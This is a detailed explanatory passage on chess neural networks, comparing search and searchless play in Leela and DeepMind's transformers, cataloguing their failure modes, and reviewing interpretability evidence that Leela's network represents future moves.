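Monroe and colleagues measured the same effect in the full Leela engine. They matched a copy running Leela-CF against one running the convolutional Leela-CNN for 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Leela-CNN could run about 160,000 simulations per game at the shortest limit and about 640,000 at the longest. Leela-CF led by 112, 111 and 105 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 7. For comparison, 14 months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to version 17, added about 46 points in similar tests.

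Leela-CF's lead was far larger, at 278 points, when both networks played by policy alone. The gains from search and from a better network therefore overlap, probably because search already corrects many of the mistakes that the better network avoids. Draws may also narrow the lead between the full engines, since about half of their games were drawn. Still, four times as much search barely reduced Leela-CF's lead, so the strongest engine needs both search and a better network.

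Leela's results against Stockfish also improved. In season 23 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Leela lost 19 pairs of games in the final and won 2. In seasons 24 and 25 it lost 9 and won 5, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, which credits the transformers with much of the improvement. Monroe and colleagues report that versions with Chessformer networks later won three of the championship's shorter events, including a 32-engine knockout in which Leela beat Stockfish in the final. These results all come from the full engine with search.

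Search helps weaker networks too. ChessLFM is a small general language model that Maxime Labonne fine-tuned on Stockfish's analysis. In Badanin's tests against handicapped Stockfish, it was rated 1687 with a single pass through the network and 2001 with its own search to a depth of three. Searching increased its time per move about 30-fold, from 24 to 759 milliseconds. Search helped ChessLFM even more in matches against Badanin's three networks. Their scores against it fell from 91–93% to 48–60%, equivalent to a gain of about 375 to 430 rating points for ChessLFM.

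But DeepMind's smallest transformer was rated 2403 in the same test, without search and in 8 milliseconds per move. So a shallow search with a weak network can lose badly to a single good evaluation of each move. It is hard to give search a fixed value in Elo points because the gain depends on the network's mistakes and on whether its evaluations are accurate enough for search to find them.

### Putting the search inside generation

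Some researchers have tried to make the network explore future positions in its own output. Badanin describes one such system, MAV, a transformer trained on several board games. It reaches grandmaster level in chess either with an external MCTS or by writing out a search as text before it moves. The second method needs no outside program, but the network still works through continuations at run time.

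In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network called DiffuSearch to produce a short continuation along with its move: Stockfish's choice, the resulting position, Stockfish's reply, the next position, and so on for four moves. DiffuSearch fills in the whole sequence together, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right and so commits to the first move before producing the rest.

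It uses discrete diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. The current position stays fixed while every token of the continuation starts out blank. The network predicts all the blanks, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and blanks out the rest. It repeats this 20 times, keeping more each time. Attention runs in both directions, so a predicted reply or position can change the first move. After the last step, the program plays the first move and discards the rest of the continuation.

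Ye and colleagues compared it with other small transformers trained on 10,000 or 100,000 games labelled by Stockfish. The Elo ratings come from their own tournaments.

| Player | Elo, 10,000 games | Elo, 100,000 games | Puzzles solved, 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1075 | 1467 | 20.8% |
| Policy and value networks with 100 MCTS simulations | 1186 | 1469 | 20.7% |
| Action-value maximisation | 1294 | 1521 | 24.3% |
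| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 | 58.5% |

DiffuSearch beats the MCTS player by more than 500 points in both settings, but that player is a poor representative of explicit search. With 100,000 games, search added just 2 points to its policy, whereas AlphaZero and Leela gained hundreds of points from search. The likely cause is the player's value network, which was rated only 1078 when it chose moves by itself. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's errors accumulated during the search. In a separate test with the smaller dataset, using more than 50 simulations brought no further improvement.

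It is also doubtful that DiffuSearch's advantage comes from anticipating good play. Ye and colleagues used the smaller dataset to train versions on different kinds of future moves and positions, then measured how often each chose Stockfish's top move. The ordinary policy did so 22.1% of the time, and a version trained on random moves and unrelated positions did so 22.7% of the time. A version trained on random moves after the first, but with the correct resulting positions, reached 39.5%. Training on Stockfish's best moves instead raised this only to 41.3%.

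So about 90% of the improvement came without any good replies in the training data. A random continuation almost never contains the refutation of a bad move, so the network must have gained mainly from learning how moves change the board. That could help a lot when a network has seen only 10,000 games, but much less when it has seen 10 million. The predicted futures were also unreliable at this scale. Only about half of the fourth moves were legal, although more training data improved the predictions considerably.

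DiffuSearch shows that training a network to predict future positions can make its immediate move much better. The evidence that the network searches is weaker, because it outputs a single line of play with no alternatives to compare. Even the version trained on 100,000 games finished 694 points below Stockfish, its teacher. Ye and colleagues had the resources to use only a hundredth of DeepMind's games, so it is unclear whether the method would still help a network that already plays well.

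## Where searchless play goes wrong

DeepMind's transformer sometimes draws games it should have won, and sometimes ruins a good position with one bad move. The draws happen largely because its input omits the game's earlier positions and its training labels give every forced mate the same value. The blunders are harder to fix without search than the draws are.

### Missing history

Under the threefold repetition rule, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The transformer receives only the current position and two move counters, so its input at the third occurrence is almost the same as at the first, and it will probably choose the same move again. A losing opponent can therefore sometimes get a draw by moving a piece back and forth.

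Ruoss and colleagues handled threefold repetition outside the network. Before choosing a move, the program checks whether any move would trigger the rule and replaces that move's predicted win percentage with 50%. Suppose the network's top move scores 92% and the next best 90%, but the top move would repeat the position for the third time. The program plays the other move. The patch also helps in bad positions, because if every move scores about 15%, a repetition at 50% becomes the best choice.

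But the repetition check covers only the next move. Suppose the program, playing White, is a rook ahead, but Black's queen can give check alternately from e1 and h4, and each time White's king has only one legal square. When a king move would complete the repetition, the program has no alternative. It needed to choose a different move before the checks began, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't plan ahead in this way. The network may still avoid some of these lines, because Stockfish's search can detect an endless series of checks and lower the training label. But the network can't detect that a position has already occurred twice.

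The cloning network that Mészáros and colleagues trained on DeepMind's data suggests how serious the problem can be. They describe no patch for repetition. On Lichess, the network drew 41% of its 100 bullet games (bullet is faster than blitz) and 35% of its 55 blitz games, but it drew only 5% of its games in their own tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish. They attribute the difference to Stockfish's ability to detect repetitions in advance. That would explain how Stockfish avoids draws when it is winning, but it should also steer toward repetition when it is losing, so there may be another reason too. They also don't report how many of the Lichess draws were repetitions.

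Searchless networks don't have to be blind to earlier positions. Leela's also read the seven preceding positions, and DeepMind could have included them too. A little search doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *Common bugs of Lichess bots*, a blog post by a Lichess user, shows that the human-imitating bot Maia runs into repetitions in a completely winning position, and that a stronger version that searches ten nodes has the same trouble. Ten nodes are probably too few to reach the repetition in most lines.

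### Winning positions that all look the same

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns. Ruoss and colleagues converted all these reports to a win percentage of 100%, so a mate in two and a mate in twelve got the same label.

Large advantages without a forced mate are nearly as hard to tell apart. With 128 equal bins, the top one starts at 127/128, or 99.2%. To find the centipawn score *c* at that edge, set the win-percentage formula equal to it:

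1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208*c*)) = 127/128

exp(−0.00368208*c*) = 1/127

*c* = ln(127) / 0.00368208 ≈ 1,316

Every advantage above about 13 pawns therefore falls in the top bin, along with all forced mates. Doubling the number of bins would raise that threshold only to about 15 pawns, because the curve is almost flat there. The smoothed targets in the conference version preserve a little more information. A label at the bottom edge of the top bin splits most of its probability evenly between the last two bins, while a label of 100% puts about four fifths in the last one. But smoothing can't distinguish one mate from another, because all mates start with the same label.

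Ruoss and colleagues show a game in which their 9-million-parameter network played White against a human with a blitz rating of 2145. The network could have forced mate in three by checking with the knight on h6, but it checked with the knight on d6, which forced mate in five. Both moves belonged in the top bin, so the training labels did not favour the quicker one.

Choosing the slower mate is harmless if White follows it through. But the program chooses each move afresh, with no record of its plan. On the next turn, a move that continues the mate scores no better than one that starts a different, longer mate. The distance to mate could go from five to six, then to four, then to seven, even though every move is correct according to the labels. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* gives the example of king and rook against a lone king, where the network can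 alternate between winning lines without ever giving mate.

The longer a won game goes on, the more chances there are to draw by repetition or make a real mistake. If each move had a 1% chance of spoiling the win, 30 extra moves would spoil it about a quarter of the time.

To reduce the problem, the program that played on Lichess used Stockfish as a check whenever the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning. If Stockfish's evaluation matched, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The bot therefore used explicit search in those positions, although the network had reached the winning position without it.

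The fallback required five moves above 99% (about +1,248 centipawns), so it didn't apply when only two or three moves kept such a large advantage. Ruoss and colleagues don't report how often the program used Stockfish's choice or what its rating would have been without the fallback. It probably matters more for the rating against bots, since bots tend to play on in lost positions.

Better labels could address the cause directly, for example by scoring a mate in three slightly above a mate in five. The network could also have an output like Leela's third head, which estimates how many moves the game has left. A program could then choose the shorter of two wins without searching.

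### A bishop lost to a pawn move

Most of the transformer's losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder instead. In one published example, the transformer played Black and material was level after White's 21st move. The pieces that matter stood as follows:

| Side | Pieces |
|---|---|
| White | King g1, queen f3, rook e1, knight d2, pawns f2, g3 and h3 |
| Black | Bishop c8, queen f7, knight e7, pawn f6 |

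Black played 21...Bxh3, capturing a pawn with the bishop from c8. The pawn looked free because the pawn on g3 blocked White's queen from reaching h3 along the third rank.

White replied 22.g4, a non-capturing move that opened the queen's path to the bishop and blocked the diagonal the bishop had arrived on. If the bishop took the pawn on g4, White's queen would recapture. White could also capture the bishop on g2 or f1. Black attacked the g4 pawn with 22...f5, and White took the bishop with 23.Qxh3. After 23...fxg4 24.Qxg4, Black had lost a bishop and a pawn for two pawns. White eventually won with checkmate on move 61.

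A program that counted material after White's reply would still have shown Black a pawn ahead, because White doesn't take the bishop until the fourth move of the line, counting both players' turns. Stockfish would almost certainly have found this in 50 milliseconds, so its label for the capture would have been low. The error therefore comes from how the network approximates such labels in a position outside its training data. A program that explored the replies could have caught it before moving.

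The program plays the move with the highest of about 30 estimates, which makes errors in those estimates more harmful. If the network underrates a good move, the program can often play another good one, but if it badly overrates a poor move, the program plays that move. If the network overrated one legal move in a thousand by enough to rank it first, then with 29 legal moves per position this would happen in nearly 3% of positions, or about once in a 40-move game.

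This may help explain why the masters who reviewed the network's games for Ruoss and colleagues called its play optimistic. They found that it tended to choose moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even when those moves weren't objectively correct. Stockfish's evaluations don't reward setting problems, so the tendency probably comes from errors in the network's estimates, though Ruoss and colleagues didn't test this. Human opponents often failed to punish the errors. In another of the published games, the network sacrificed a piece to expose the opponent's king. Stockfish evaluated the sacrifice as unsound, but the opponent blundered six moves later and lost.

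### Changing its evaluation one move later

In a third game, again with the transformer as Black, the network gave a bad evaluation and then a better one on its next turn. White had just moved a knight to b4, where Black's rook on b3 could take it. The network strongly favoured 18...Rxb4 and rated Black's position as better, but Stockfish rated White's as better and recommended moving Black's knight to d4. The masters' later analysis supported Stockfish.

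The game continued 19.Nxb4 Nxb4 20.Qa4+, with White's queen attacking the king and the knight on b4 at once. Black moved the king, and White took the knight. Black had given up a rook and a knight for two knights, a loss of two points on the usual count. (Black still won the game, on move 45.)

The network's evaluation was wrong when six moves of the line remained, but it agreed with Stockfish's when four remained, after White had recaptured on b4. With no added chess knowledge, a two-move search using the same network could have evaluated that later position before Black gave up the rook and used the result to choose Black's move.

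Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how often such changes happen with an older Leela network. For each of 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, they recorded Leela's evaluation, played its recommended move and had Leela evaluate the new position. If the first evaluation was right and the move was best, the second should be almost the same from that player's point of view. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

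| Search nodes | Difference above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 11.2% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.03% | less than 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.03% | less than 0.01% | 0% |

Without search, the evaluation changed by at least 0.25, or 12.5 percentage points of expected score, after about one recommended move in nine. Since the network was the same throughout, the improvement comes from search.

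These figures don't count blunders. A large difference shows that at least one of the two evaluations was wrong, but not which one. The comparison may also make search look better than it is, because two searches one move apart examine many of the same later positions and can make the same mistake. Search didn't remove every failure either. In one position from a master game, Leela with 400 nodes gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move, which allowed White to force mate, its estimate for Black fell to 0%.

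### Longer mates are harder

Puzzles with forced mates show how searchless accuracy changes as the win gets further away. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's BT4, using only its policy, on 20,000 positions for each length up to mate in four, and on 4,465 positions with a mate in exactly five. To pass, the network had to keep a forced mate with every move it chose, and any move that did so counted.

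| Forced mate | Solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| In one | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| In two | 98.8% | 99% |
| In three | 92.6% | 94% |
| In four | 77.2% | 83% |
| In five | 58.0% | 75% |

Some decline is inevitable because a longer mate requires more correct moves. The last column roughly corrects for this. To solve a mate in five, the network has to find the first move and then solve the mate in four that remains. If those remaining mates are as hard as the ones in the mate-in-four test, it finds the first move in 58.0/77.2, or about 75%, of the positions. The corrected figures still clearly decline, so even the first move seems harder to find in longer mates.

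One would expect this if the network can follow a line for only a limited number of moves. But long mates may also involve rarer patterns or more quiet moves, and the test doesn't separate these factors from length. A move that gives up the forced mate may also still win the game.

The value head can miss these wins as well. Miłosz and colleagues looked at puzzle positions where BT4 chose the wrong move but a fine-tuned version chose the right one. BT4's median estimate of its winning chance minus its losing chance was only 0.02, so it typically rated these positions as almost exactly balanced. A value head with this error would be unlikely to correct the policy unless the program looked further down the winning line. Lack of search isn't the only possible cause of such failures, since some Leela networks favor the right move in their middle layers but output a different one.

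### Unfamiliar positions

DeepMind's smallest network was rated 1539 in Chess960 (Fischer random chess), 515 points below its rating of 2054 in ordinary chess. Lichess rates the variant separately, so the difference is approximate.

Mészáros and colleagues studied unfamiliar positions more closely in October 2025. They tested their cloning network on kinds of positions they had removed from its training data, and on boards that ordinary games never produce, such as shuffled starting positions. They used no external filter to remove illegal moves.

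| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move | Among its top three | Among its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
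| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Any shuffled starting position | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The network clearly learned more about legal moves than it could have by memorizing positions. On the unfamiliar puzzles, it tried to move a pinned piece in only 4 of the 342 positions that had one. In one case it tried to give checkmate with a queen that was shielding its own king from attack.

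The network's choice of good moves carried over less well, though some of the percentages are misleading. The top-ten scores for the starting positions are high partly because a player has at most 20 legal moves at the start of a game. Mészáros and colleagues note that the network and Stockfish mostly avoid moving a pawn by one square, which leaves about 12. If Stockfish's ten best moves all came from those 12, a random choice among them would score 83%. The top-move score of 23% is better evidence of skill, because a random choice would score about 8%.

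The network also seems to carry opening patterns from ordinary chess into Chess960. In 72% of the 959 starting positions, it advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares. Stockfish played one of those moves in only 28% and adapted its play more to the arrangement of the pieces.

The training labels may explain part of the poor agreement with Stockfish on boards with extra pieces. When several moves tied for Stockfish's highest win percentage, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily as the best. All moves that forced mate tied at 100%, so the labels used to train a cloning network did not consistently favor the fastest mate. Stockfish's choices in the test did favor it, and boards with three queens often offer many mates.

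The same caution applies to the custom boards where White had 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks and Black had only a king. White was winning on practically all of them, so a move that disagreed with Stockfish usually didn't give up the win. The network chose one of Stockfish's ten best moves 13.8% of the time. A typical board of this kind has roughly 70 legal moves, so random choice would do the same about 14% of the time. This suggests that the network had almost no ability to pick out the best moves there, even if many of its choices still won.

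### Whole games in unfamiliar variants

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play 500 games in each of three variants against engines that search. The opponents were five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In the third variant, Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built to win by checkmate, so the researchers used Fairy-Stockfish, which includes the variant's rules.

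| Variant | Score against weakened engines | Place among six players | Lichess rating | Lichess players rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 61% | 3rd | 1550 (bullet) | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 36% | 5th | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 15% | 6th | 1178 | 8.4% |

Horde was the hardest test, but the network didn't play it at random. It won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. (The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) It may have done better as Black because Black has to capture all of White's pieces, and captures are often good in ordinary chess. Its moves were also legal more often as Black, 97.2% against 94.7%. The searching engines adapted better, but only because programmers had given them the rules and goal of Horde, which the network never received.

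The Chess960 result is the more useful comparison because the goal stays the same. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side before the contest began, so unfamiliar openings alone can't explain the fall from 61% to 36%. The network was evidently also weaker in the positions that came from the unusual starts.

On Lichess, by contrast, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 as in bullet. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans, like the network, rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the variant weakens both sides, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in either game. DeepMind's result fits this explanation, since its network's much lower Chess960 rating came from games against bots.

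The Lichess ratings are weak evidence, though. The network faced humans in 57% of its Chess960 games but only 14% of its bullet games, and its opponents' average rating was 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in bullet. It scored 30% in Chess960, which would imply a rating of about 1890 if every opponent were rated 2041, but it received only 1571. Its opponents' ratings must therefore have varied widely, or its own rating hadn't settled after 100 games.

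Search doesn't remove every problem with unfamiliar boards. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or reflecting the board can't change the result. In 0.6% of them, Leela's evaluations of the equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, even with 400 nodes of search. When the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to look for failures, they found up to nine times as many as with random sampling, even with 1,600 nodes.

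It is unclear how much of the loss of strength in Chess960 comes from missing search and how much from the network's poorer evaluations. Stockfish differs from the cloning network in both respects, so its better results can't separate the two causes. A more direct test would add the same amount of search to one network in ordinary chess and in Chess960. If search closed most of the gap in strength between the two games, the network's evaluations would still be good enough to guide search in unfamiliar positions. If the gap stayed the same, poorer evaluations would be the more likely cause.

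## Evidence that Leela's network looks ahead

Ratings and puzzle scores can't show whether a network works through a sequence of moves or recognises a pattern, so Jenner and colleagues examined the calculation inside T82, one of Leela's transformers. They found that when the network solves a hard tactical puzzle, its choice of move often depends on information stored at the square it will move to on the following turn.

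Lead author Erik Jenner and his colleagues use "look-ahead" in the broad sense of representing specific future moves and using them to choose the present one. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner said the team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network but had to settle for this broader kind of look-ahead.

The paper uses one puzzle as its example throughout. In it, Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7, and White has a rook on d4.

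| Move | Player | What happens | Target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | White | Knight to g6, check | g6 |
| 2nd | Black | Pawn takes knight, the only reply | g6 |
| 3rd | White | Rook to h4, checkmate | h4 |

A move's source square is where the piece starts, and its target square is where it lands. The knight move loses a knight unless the rook can then give mate on h4. If the network looks ahead in this position, its score for the knight move should depend on something it has computed about h4.

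### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions are at least three moves long, then applied three filters, which left about 22,500 puzzles (2.5%).

Easy puzzles were removed using Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle was dropped if this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. A network that small can learn little beyond simple heuristics, so the puzzles it fails are more likely to require more than heuristics.

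The researchers also required T82 to give at least 50% probability to every move of the winning side, because they were looking for one particular future move inside the network. They know which move to look for when T82 solves a puzzle, but when it fails, it could be representing any of many wrong lines.

Finally, the opponent's reply had to be obvious, meaning that Little Demon 2 gave it a probability of at least 50%. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on Black's choice, so there would be no single third move to look for.

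They set these thresholds by eye from a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results. But the idea of filtering with a weak network came after what Jenner and colleagues, in a post about the project, describe as noisy early results and often small effects on ordinary tactics puzzles, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of them. The results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles a weak network could solve. This is a reasonable way to find out whether look-ahead occurs at all, but the average effects below come from positions chosen to bring it out.

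They also fine-tuned T82 to work without the earlier positions it normally takes as input. The main experiments need altered versions of each board, and inventing a plausible history for every altered board would have been hard. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original, both on the puzzles and in games between the two. Some attention heads that they had already interpreted still seemed to have the same function.

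### Activation patching

The main experiments use activation patching, in which researchers overwrite some of a network's internal values, or activations, with values saved from a run on a different input, then observe how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

*PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the researcher gives the model the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one activation with the matching one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks; if not, the information was elsewhere.

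In chess, the two inputs are a puzzle and a slightly altered copy of it. In the knight puzzle, the altered copy has a pawn on h6, between h4 and the black king. The pawn blocks the rook's check, so giving up the knight no longer works. Jenner and colleagues run the network on the altered board and save its activations. Then they run it on the original board, replace the vector for one square after one layer with the saved vector, and run the remaining layers as usual. If the probability of the knight move falls, the original vector held information that the network needed.

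Jenner and colleagues insert activations from a board where the right move fails, which tests whether the network needs the original ones. The *PatchLens* example works in the opposite direction, inserting the activation that should produce the answer of interest to test whether that activation is enough to produce it.

Jenner and colleagues wanted altered boards with small changes that ruin the tactic without looking important. If the altered board differed from the puzzle in many ways, nearly every activation would differ too, and replacing almost any of them would affect the output. A change that put the knight's target square under attack by another pawn would change the output of even a simple heuristic.

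They generated a few hundred candidates for a typical position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. A candidate had to meet three conditions:

- T82's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
- Little Demon 2's log odds for that move (a measure explained below) fall by no more than 0.2.
- T82 doesn't rate the altered position as much better for the side to move, since that would usually mean the change had created some other excellent move.

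They chose the remaining candidate that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least. This focuses the experiment on whatever lets T82 solve puzzles that the tiny network can't.

### What the network stores on h4

Jenner and colleagues measure the damage from each replacement in log odds. If *p* is the probability of the correct move, its log odds are

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A 50% probability has log odds of 0, and 90% has log odds of about 2.2. The same drop in log odds lowers the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point.

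| Drop in log odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

In the knight puzzle, the square where replacing the vector does the most damage changes across the layers. It is h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers.

Two of these results follow from how the network works. The two input boards differ only on h6, so all later differences must start there. At the output, the knight move's score depends only on the vectors on its source square and g6.

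The importance of h4 is surprising because the square is empty on both boards, so its vector starts out the same in both runs. By the middle layers, attention has moved information from other squares into that vector, and the network needs this information to choose the knight move.

The same pattern holds across the whole dataset. Replacing the vector on the third move's target square after layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14) lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the altered square or squares. Replacing the vector on that square lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average. This is a demanding comparison because it sets one square chosen in advance against the most damaging of about 61 others.

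The effect varied a lot around this average. Jenner told Filan that the interventions had no effect on some of the filtered puzzles. The team looked at a number of these and could usually think of a reason, but Jenner acknowledged that these after-the-fact explanations might not convince readers. When the interventions did have an effect, it was often large, reducing the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

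The target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, has no comparable importance of its own, even though a network that follows a line would presumably need information about all its moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their dataset may be too obvious to require much computation. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network wouldn't make the first move look worse, so this test could miss a reply that the network does represent.

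### A head that links the third move to the first

Jenner and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time to find out how information on h4 affects the knight move's score. Replacing the output of L12H12, a head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than doing so for any of the other 359 heads.

In attention head L12H12, the weight that brings information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle) is often large. It was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles, compared with about 0.02% if every weight were equally likely to be the largest.

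Jenner and colleagues then set only this weight to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to take a move from a 50% probability to about 18%. That is a striking effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

The result also fits the timing in the patching experiment. The third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, but after layer 12 the first move's target square matters more. A head in layer 12 that copies information from the third move's target to the first move's target would produce this change.

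Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. "Time" here means the order of the moves, not the order of the network's layers.

L12H12 can't be the only route, though, because deleting the weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5 in most puzzles. In those puzzles, other heads may carry the same information or the network may not need it, and the explanation could differ from puzzle to puzzle.

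### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

A player who considers putting a rook on h4 also has to work out what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of this in what they call piece-movement heads, whose attention patterns resemble the legal moves of a particular piece. A knight head, for example, mostly connects squares that are a knight's move apart. They inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the network.

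The network gets some of this geometry from its input. In T82, part of each square's input records which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move. The heads still had to learn to tell the piece types apart and make use of the connections.

The experiment blocks information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that will land there. In the knight puzzle, this would stop information from h4 reaching other squares through the 29 rook heads. Jenner and colleagues still let it reach the third move's source square, here d4, so that the network can connect the two ends of the rook's move. But the network loses the route it could use to work out the consequences of a rook on h4, such as an attack on the king.

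They ran this test only on puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, so that there would be later consequences to consider. The knight puzzle ends in mate on the third move, so it illustrates the method but was not part of the test. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

Blocking information from a random square had little effect, and so did blocking information from the tactically important square in the heads for other piece types. The second control is more convincing because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any interference with an important square causes damage. The damage depends on whether the heads match the piece that will arrive on the third move.

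This intervention is much less precise than deleting one weight in L12H12. It removes more than 1,800 weights, one for each of 63 receiving squares in each of 29 rook heads. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that these heads probably also have many simpler functions, such as showing which pieces attack each other on the current board.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that h4 holds important information but doesn't identify that information. To test whether the network encodes the third move itself, Jenner and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained a probe, a small model that predicts a given piece of information from a network's activations.

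Their probe copies the form of the attention calculation in L12H12. It takes the vector *h* on the first move's target square *t*<sub>1</sub>, compares it with the vector on every square *y*, and estimates the probability that *y* is the third move's target *t*<sub>3</sub>:

Pr(*t*<sub>3</sub> = *y* | *t*<sub>1</sub>) = softmax<sub>*y*</sub>[ (*U h<sub>y</sub>*) · (*V h*<sub>*t*<sub>1</sub></sub>) + *c* ]

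The learned matrices *U* and *V* each reduce a vector of 768 numbers to 32, and the dot product of the two short vectors gives the square's score. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The learned term *c* does not affect the probabilities if it is the same for every square. For example, if h4 scored 5 and every other square scored 0, h4 would get *e*<sup>5</sup> / (*e*<sup>5</sup> + 63), or about 70%.

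This probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, takes the third move's target square and predicts that move's source square. In the knight puzzle, the first probe should pick h4 and the second should pick d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The abstract describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but the detailed results give it as the accuracy for the target square. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) later reported 90% on 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same criteria, before turning to puzzles that the network fails to solve.

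A probe can sometimes work out an answer that the network itself never computed. To check for this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of T82 with random parameters, and its accuracy was only 15%. This is well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about where the pieces stand. But it is far below the 92% reached with the trained network, so training must have made the third move much easier to read.

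High accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe reads. Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been very suggestive but hard to interpret. When the team subtracted the direction the probe had found from the network's activations, performance often suffered, but random changes to the activations did similar damage. The team also had no experiment in which adding a different future move to the activations made the network choose a different first move. That would be much stronger evidence than a drop in performance, which can have many causes, because a specific and correct change of move would be hard to get by accident.

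The probe clearly concerns a future move but gives only a correlation. The interventions add causal evidence by showing that certain information affects the output, and the probe supports the inference that this information is about the future.

Jenner and colleagues also repeated the patching and ablation experiments with the value head, measuring changes in the network's predicted chance of winning. The results were similar, and replacing the output of L12H12 had about as large an effect as before. This shows that the same information affects both the network's choice of move and its evaluation of the position. The value-head results don't independently confirm the earlier ones, because the policy and value heads share nearly all of the network's computation.

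### Why sacrifices dominate the results

In the knight puzzle, the first and second moves land on the same square because Black captures the piece that has just moved there. The first two moves share a square in 83% of the filtered puzzles and 47% of the original ones. Sacrifices are probably hard for Little Demon 2, so removing the puzzles it solves leaves a higher proportion with sacrifices.

In the other 17%, roughly 3,800 puzzles, all the effects are weaker, but most keep the same general pattern. For example, the third move's target still stands out. The exception is the experiment on single weights in L12H12, where deleting the weight between the third and first moves' targets does less damage than deleting the head's other 4,095 weights.

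In the 83% of puzzles where the first and second moves share a target square, L12H12 might be linking the third move to the second rather than the first. Jenner and colleagues tested this on the puzzles where the squares differ. Deleting the weight between the third and second moves' targets had even less effect than deleting the one between the third and first, so this explanation is unlikely.

They suggest that L12H12 may be specialised for sacrifices and do something else in other positions. Cruz (2025) likewise found that the head matters most when the first two moves share a square. That follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also examines longer and alternative lines.

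The effects might also be weaker because the network depends less on the result of looking ahead when the first move is a quiet move or a capture, even if it looks ahead just as much. A sacrifice makes no sense without its follow-up, so hiding the third move should make the network much less likely to choose the first. A quiet move or a capture may have other merits, and the network could still choose it for those.

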